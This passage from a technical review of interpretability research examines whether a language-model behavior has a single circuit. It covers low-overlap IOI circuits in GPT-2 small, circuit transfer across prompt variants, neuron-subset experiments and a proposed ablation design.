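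| Combined removal and restoration search | Which connections does either search find? | At most twice one search | Components with mixed roles |
| Knockout completeness | Do the circuit and the model respond alike to damage? | Two runs per prompt for each set removed | Sets that researchers never try |
| Attribution graph | Which active features led to this answer? | Training a transcoder, then building a graph for each prompt | Inactive features, and why heads attend where they do |
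| MAttr | Which sets preserve the behavior? | One training run for all circuit sizes | Backups, and components that oppose the answer |
| JuntaLearner | Which sets stop the behavior when removed? | One training run, plus any search for settings | Helpers whose effect disappears when another component goes |

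## Whether a behavior has only one circuit

More than one circuit may pass every test. In the invented system, suppose a circuit passes if it keeps at least 8 of the 10 points. Six of the 16 combinations pass: {A, C}, {A, D}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} and all four components. A mechanism is the series of steps by which a model computes an answer, while a circuit is a set of parts selected by a researcher. The intact system produces its score in only one way, so the number of passing circuits can differ from the number of mechanisms.

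When researchers find several circuits for one behavior, any of these could be true:

- *Different mechanisms for different prompts*: the model might handle a sentence with two people one way and a sentence with three people another way. "Distributed" then means spread across prompts, and each prompt may still have one clean component.
- *Parallel mechanisms*: several mechanisms contribute to the same answer on the same prompt, so they have to share the credit for it.
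- *One mechanism with many circuits*: the model computes the answer in one way, but researchers can leave out different parts and still get the right result. "Distributed" then describes the list of acceptable explanations more than the computation.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer every time when run alone. They then looked for ways to explain each circuit by treating its neurons as logic gates that fit their activity. They found an average of 536 explanations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

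The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that carry out their steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 different assignments of steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So testing the internal steps as well as the output still didn't single out one algorithm.

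As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models perform many tasks with the same components, which may similarly limit the number of circuit explanations.

These counts exaggerate the variety of mechanisms. XOR has only four possible inputs, so very different circuits can easily produce the same outputs, and a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new one. The circuit test also didn't require the rest of the network to fail without the circuit. But the results show that reproducing the output, or even matching an algorithm's steps, isn't enough to identify a unique explanation, and choosing the smallest circuit didn't identify one either.

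### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in language models. Their search learns which connections to keep while setting all the others to zero. It favors circuits that solve the task, use few connections and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task without them. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

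On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each with 100% accuracy. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46, though the paper describes the overlap as close to chance. Without the penalty, two circuits found with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

They then ran 20 searches with the penalty. Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The researchers take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and the 11 shared connections alone solved more than 90% of the prompts.

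The standard for passing was also low, since a circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. When Chen, Jin and colleagues used Edge Pruning to train IOI circuits only to choose the right answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. The minimum overlap rose to 34% when they trained the circuits to match the model's probabilities for every word. This suggests that some of the variety arose because the circuits had to reproduce only a small part of what the model does.

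Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits, unlike backups, are all active in the intact model. Their removal results make this doubtful. Removing the smaller IOI circuit leaves 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. A fully independent mechanism should have kept working. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

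The invented system shows how a circuit can work by itself without being active in the intact system. {B, C} scores 6 alone and shares no components with {A, D}, which scores 8, but B contributes nothing while A is on.

### The argument that low-overlap circuits must exist

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a proof that a model can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. It rests on three premises, and the steps are as follows:

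1. Local linearity: each connection has a fixed effect on the logits, so a circuit's total effect is the sum of its connections' effects, plus a small error.
2. Many combinations: there are so many possible circuits that some of these sums must nearly coincide. If there are enough of them, two circuits with nearly equal sums will also have few connections in common.
3. A decision margin: the model's top answer leads by at least a fixed amount on every prompt. If a circuit changes each logit by less than half that amount, its top answer stays the same.

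To make step 2 precise, the proof rounds every logit to the nearest multiple of δ and groups circuits whose rounded results match. The number of groups, K, is at most

K ≤ (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

Here s is the number of connections in a circuit, B is the largest effect a connection can have on one logit, D is the number of logits across all prompts, and the brackets mean rounding up. A low-overlap pair must exist if

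(number of circuits of size s) / K > 1 + V

where V is the number of circuits that overlap heavily with any given one.

Linearity is a poor assumption for these circuits. It may hold for small changes to the intact model, but isolating the IOI circuits above means setting about 96% of the connections to zero. Head 9.9's interaction with the rest of the model is almost as large as its restoration effect, so its contribution can't be a fixed amount.

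The margin premise is that the logits of every circuit considered are within half the margin of the model's. This assumes much of what the proof is meant to establish. Step 2 shows only that two circuits give similar results to each other, and both could be equally wrong, so the proof relies on the margin premise to conclude that they match the model.

There may also be too few combinations. The proof counts one connection for each head and MLP block, which makes 156 in GPT-2 small and allows at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If each logit could take ten distinguishable values, 46 logits would produce 10⁴⁶ groups, more than the number of circuits. Each new prompt adds more logits. Dividing the model into finer connections, as the experiments do, raises this limit but doesn't remove it. If the groups outnumber the circuits, low-overlap circuits may still exist, but the proof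 no longer guarantees them.

The experiments are better evidence of parallel mechanisms than the proof is. Even if every premise held, the proof wouldn't show that a model has them, because it requires only that different sums be nearly equal, which can happen within a single mechanism.

### A circuit with three connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues found that three of the 11 shared connections were enough to solve 86.7% of IOI prompts. These three run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7 (the copy suppression head), and from that head to the output.

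This is probably because "John" appears twice. With the head's query and key inputs set to zero, its attention doesn't depend on the text, so it probably suppresses every name it attends to. That would suppress "John" more than "Mary", and the circuit would give the right answer without a name mover. If so, the circuit solves the task by a method that plays at most a minor part in the intact model, where head 10.7 suppresses the right answer.

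Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The researchers conclude that no single connection is necessary. These results don't measure how much the three-step chain matters, though. One cut already breaks the chain, so the damage from a second cut must come through other paths that use the same connections.

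When the researchers prohibited all three connections, their search found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It did find sparse, accurate circuits after they separated the prompts by the order of the names. But separating the prompts makes the task easier, because if the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can choose that name without identifying which one repeats. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model can do IOI without these connections.

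### Different prompts, different circuits

Researchers usually search for one circuit over a whole set of prompts, which can hide differences between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by deliberately mixing two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. One was addition, and the other was remembering which object is in which box. A circuit found on either task failed on the other, but a circuit found on an equal mixture worked for both:

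| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A faithful circuit can therefore combine separate mechanisms, and researchers can't detect this from its faithfulness score.

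To see whether the same thing happens within a task, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in three models. A transfer counted as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse on a variant than that variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
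|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of the 136 pairs, or 32%. Counting each direction separately gives a higher success rate, with 172 of 272 transfers succeeding, or 63%. Success in one direction may mean that one circuit contains what the other needs, so the seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms.

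In one large failure, a Qwen2.5 7B circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Performance fell gradually as the positions moved further apart, which suggests that the mechanism also changes gradually, rather than the model switching between two separate mechanisms.

The noise estimate came from resampling only the test prompts. Resampling the prompts used to find the circuits changes the circuits considerably, so some apparent differences between variants may come from the search. A better baseline would be how well a circuit transfers to another sample of the same variant.

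The researchers also tried grouping prompts automatically by which connections seemed important on each one. This largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed in both directions. In four of the seven, the circuits for different groups also clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, grouping wasn't consistently better than a random split. Grouping can therefore detect strong differences between prompts but not subtle ones.

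### Different circuits, one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes the missing baseline. It divides words into bands by how often they appear in the model's training data, then searches for circuits that continue a repeated sequence of words from each band. It runs the search three times per band, each time with a new sample of words.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the same band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and circuits for different bands by 0.366. The difference is statistically reliable but far smaller than the variation between searches on one band. Circuits from repeated searches also reached 99% to 102% of the original accuracy on each other's prompts.

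Connections that the search selected for one band also helped with the others. Across the five models, adding them to a common core raised accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions (four bands and a mixture) recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The connections shared by all five conditions recovered much less, only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. The common mechanism therefore doesn't correspond to one fixed list of connections.

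The researchers checked whether their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or give an answer memorized in training, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components in six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although mechanisms in a large model may be harder to separate.

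The paper also replaced the residual stream for a word in one band with the stream for a word in another band. All but the smallest model then gave the answer from the inserted stream at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer.

### Subsets of a neuron group

Overlap is easier to study within a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) begins with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A 32-billion-parameter model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 particular neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not.

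Yavuz used the same kind of question in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, but did not test those 18 neurons. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model first has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the activity they have on the simpler question about the main character. This made the model favor the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) on 28 of 32 questions, while the same change to 12 random neurons did so on none.

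Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. Changing the answer usually took only a few neurons, between one and eight depending on the question and model. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had a small lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where it led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

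Simple addition could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.75. If the lead is 3, any five neurons will reverse it, so two separate sets of five can each do so. If the lead is 6, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects did roughly add up, so separate subsets that each change the answer may just be parts of one sum.

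The selected neurons typically lowered the lead by 150–190% of its original size on the question used to select them, enough to reverse it, but they lowered it by only 9–18% on other questions. This could mean that the model uses a different mechanism for each question, or one mechanism that stores different facts in different neurons.

### Where the studies disagree

The studies vary different things and set different standards for success:

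| Study | What varies | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | The circuit, algorithm or reading of the neurons | Perfect accuracy, or matching an algorithm's steps |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues | The search, with a penalty for overlap | Preferring the right answer with everything else set to zero |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* | Wording, complexity and subject matter | Matching the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit |
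| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Predicting the right word, with other connections patched from a contrast prompt |
| Yavuz | The subset of 12 chosen neurons | Changing the model's preferred answer |

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* agree on the kind of task they both tested, continuing a repeated sequence, though their overall conclusions seem opposed. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, circuits for this task transferred in both directions in all nine pairs. The failures in that paper came mostly from IOI and the box task, where the variants changed the structure of the problem as well as the words.

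The two papers interpret partial transfer differently. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words got 92% of prompts with common words right, while circuits for common words got only 72% of prompts with rarer words right. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* would probably count this as transfer in one direction and as possible evidence of different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to the larger size of the circuits found for rarer words. Those circuits may have kept more of the same mechanism, so an uneven result alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

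Chen, Jin and colleagues disagree more directly with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Both found accurate circuits with low overlap, and each found a smaller set of recurring connections that performs most of the task. But Chen, Jin and colleagues infer several competing mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* infers one. The evidence so far favors one mechanism with many circuits for continuing sequences. It is less clear for IOI, because the three-connection circuit may use a method the intact model doesn't rely on.

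None of the five studies directly tests for parallel mechanisms in a pretrained language model. The best evidence comes from other work, such as the pronoun study in which models seem to combine several rules. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* also cites research on factual recall that found several independent mechanisms whose contributions are added together.

### What a clean component can still claim

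If many circuits pass, researchers can't call a component essential just because it belongs to one of them. They can make a stronger claim if the component belongs to all of them, provided they also report the standard for passing. In the invented system, A belongs to all six circuits that score at least 8. If the standard drops to 6, ten circuits pass, and two of them, {B, C} and {B, C, D}, don't include A.

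When components recur across circuits, their overlap should also be compared with chance. The two IOI circuits that share only 4.1% of their connections share 64% of their components. But each circuit uses around 70% of all components, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The shared components are therefore only weak evidence of a common mechanism in which the same heads are wired together differently.

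The evidence for induction heads is better. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that clearly attended to the word to be copied were in the core shared by every frequency condition. Researchers can therefore say that these heads take part in copying in every condition tested, even though the connections around them vary.

A component might recur only because the search method favors it. Researchers can check this by excluding the component and searching again, as Chen, Jin and colleagues did with the three connections. If the new search finds no circuit that passes, that is stronger evidence than recurrence that the behavior needs the component, although a better search might still find a circuit without it.

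Even an indispensable component may not be specific to the behavior. In a separate experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and one neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions. But replacing their activity on one question with their activity on another capital question had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city.

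### An experiment to separate the three situations

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that its results can't rule out parallel mechanisms, and that testing for them would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way. A fuller experiment could combine that test with those already described:

1. Find several circuits for each variant of the task, using a new sample of prompts each time.
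2. Test every circuit on every variant, and compare transfer between variants with transfer between samples of the same variant.
3. Choose two circuits that work on the same prompts. In the intact model, ablate the parts found only in one, then the parts found only in the other, then both sets together. Leave the shared parts in place.
4. Measure whether each set contributes to the answer in an ordinary run.
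5. Change one piece of information, such as the position of the repeated name, in each set separately and compare how the answer changes.

If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, a circuit found on one prompt variant should work less well on other variants than on new samples of the same variant. Ablating the components unique to one circuit should also mainly affect the prompts that circuit was found on. If parallel mechanisms produce the behavior on the same prompt, both sets of components should be active in an ordinary run, and ablating both should do much more damage than ablating either one.

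If one mechanism has many circuits, the shared parts may be enough to produce the behavior, so ablating both sets would do little. But the two sets might also be alternative routes for the same step, and then ablating both would stop the behavior, just as it would with parallel mechanisms. Step 5 helps distinguish alternative routes from parallel mechanisms, because routes for the same step should carry the same information and change the answer in the same way. Step 4 is needed to identify backups, which would otherwise look like a parallel mechanism. In the invented system, for example, ablating {A, D} leaves 6 points, ablating {B, C} leaves 8 and ablating both leaves none, even though B is inactive in the intact system.

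Researchers could start with Chen, Jin and colleagues' two IOI circuits. They could ablate the 1,062 connections found only in the smaller circuit and the 1,193 found only in the larger one, separately and together, while keeping the 96 that both circuits share. They should run the test both ways, replacing the ablated values with zeros and with values from a contrast prompt.
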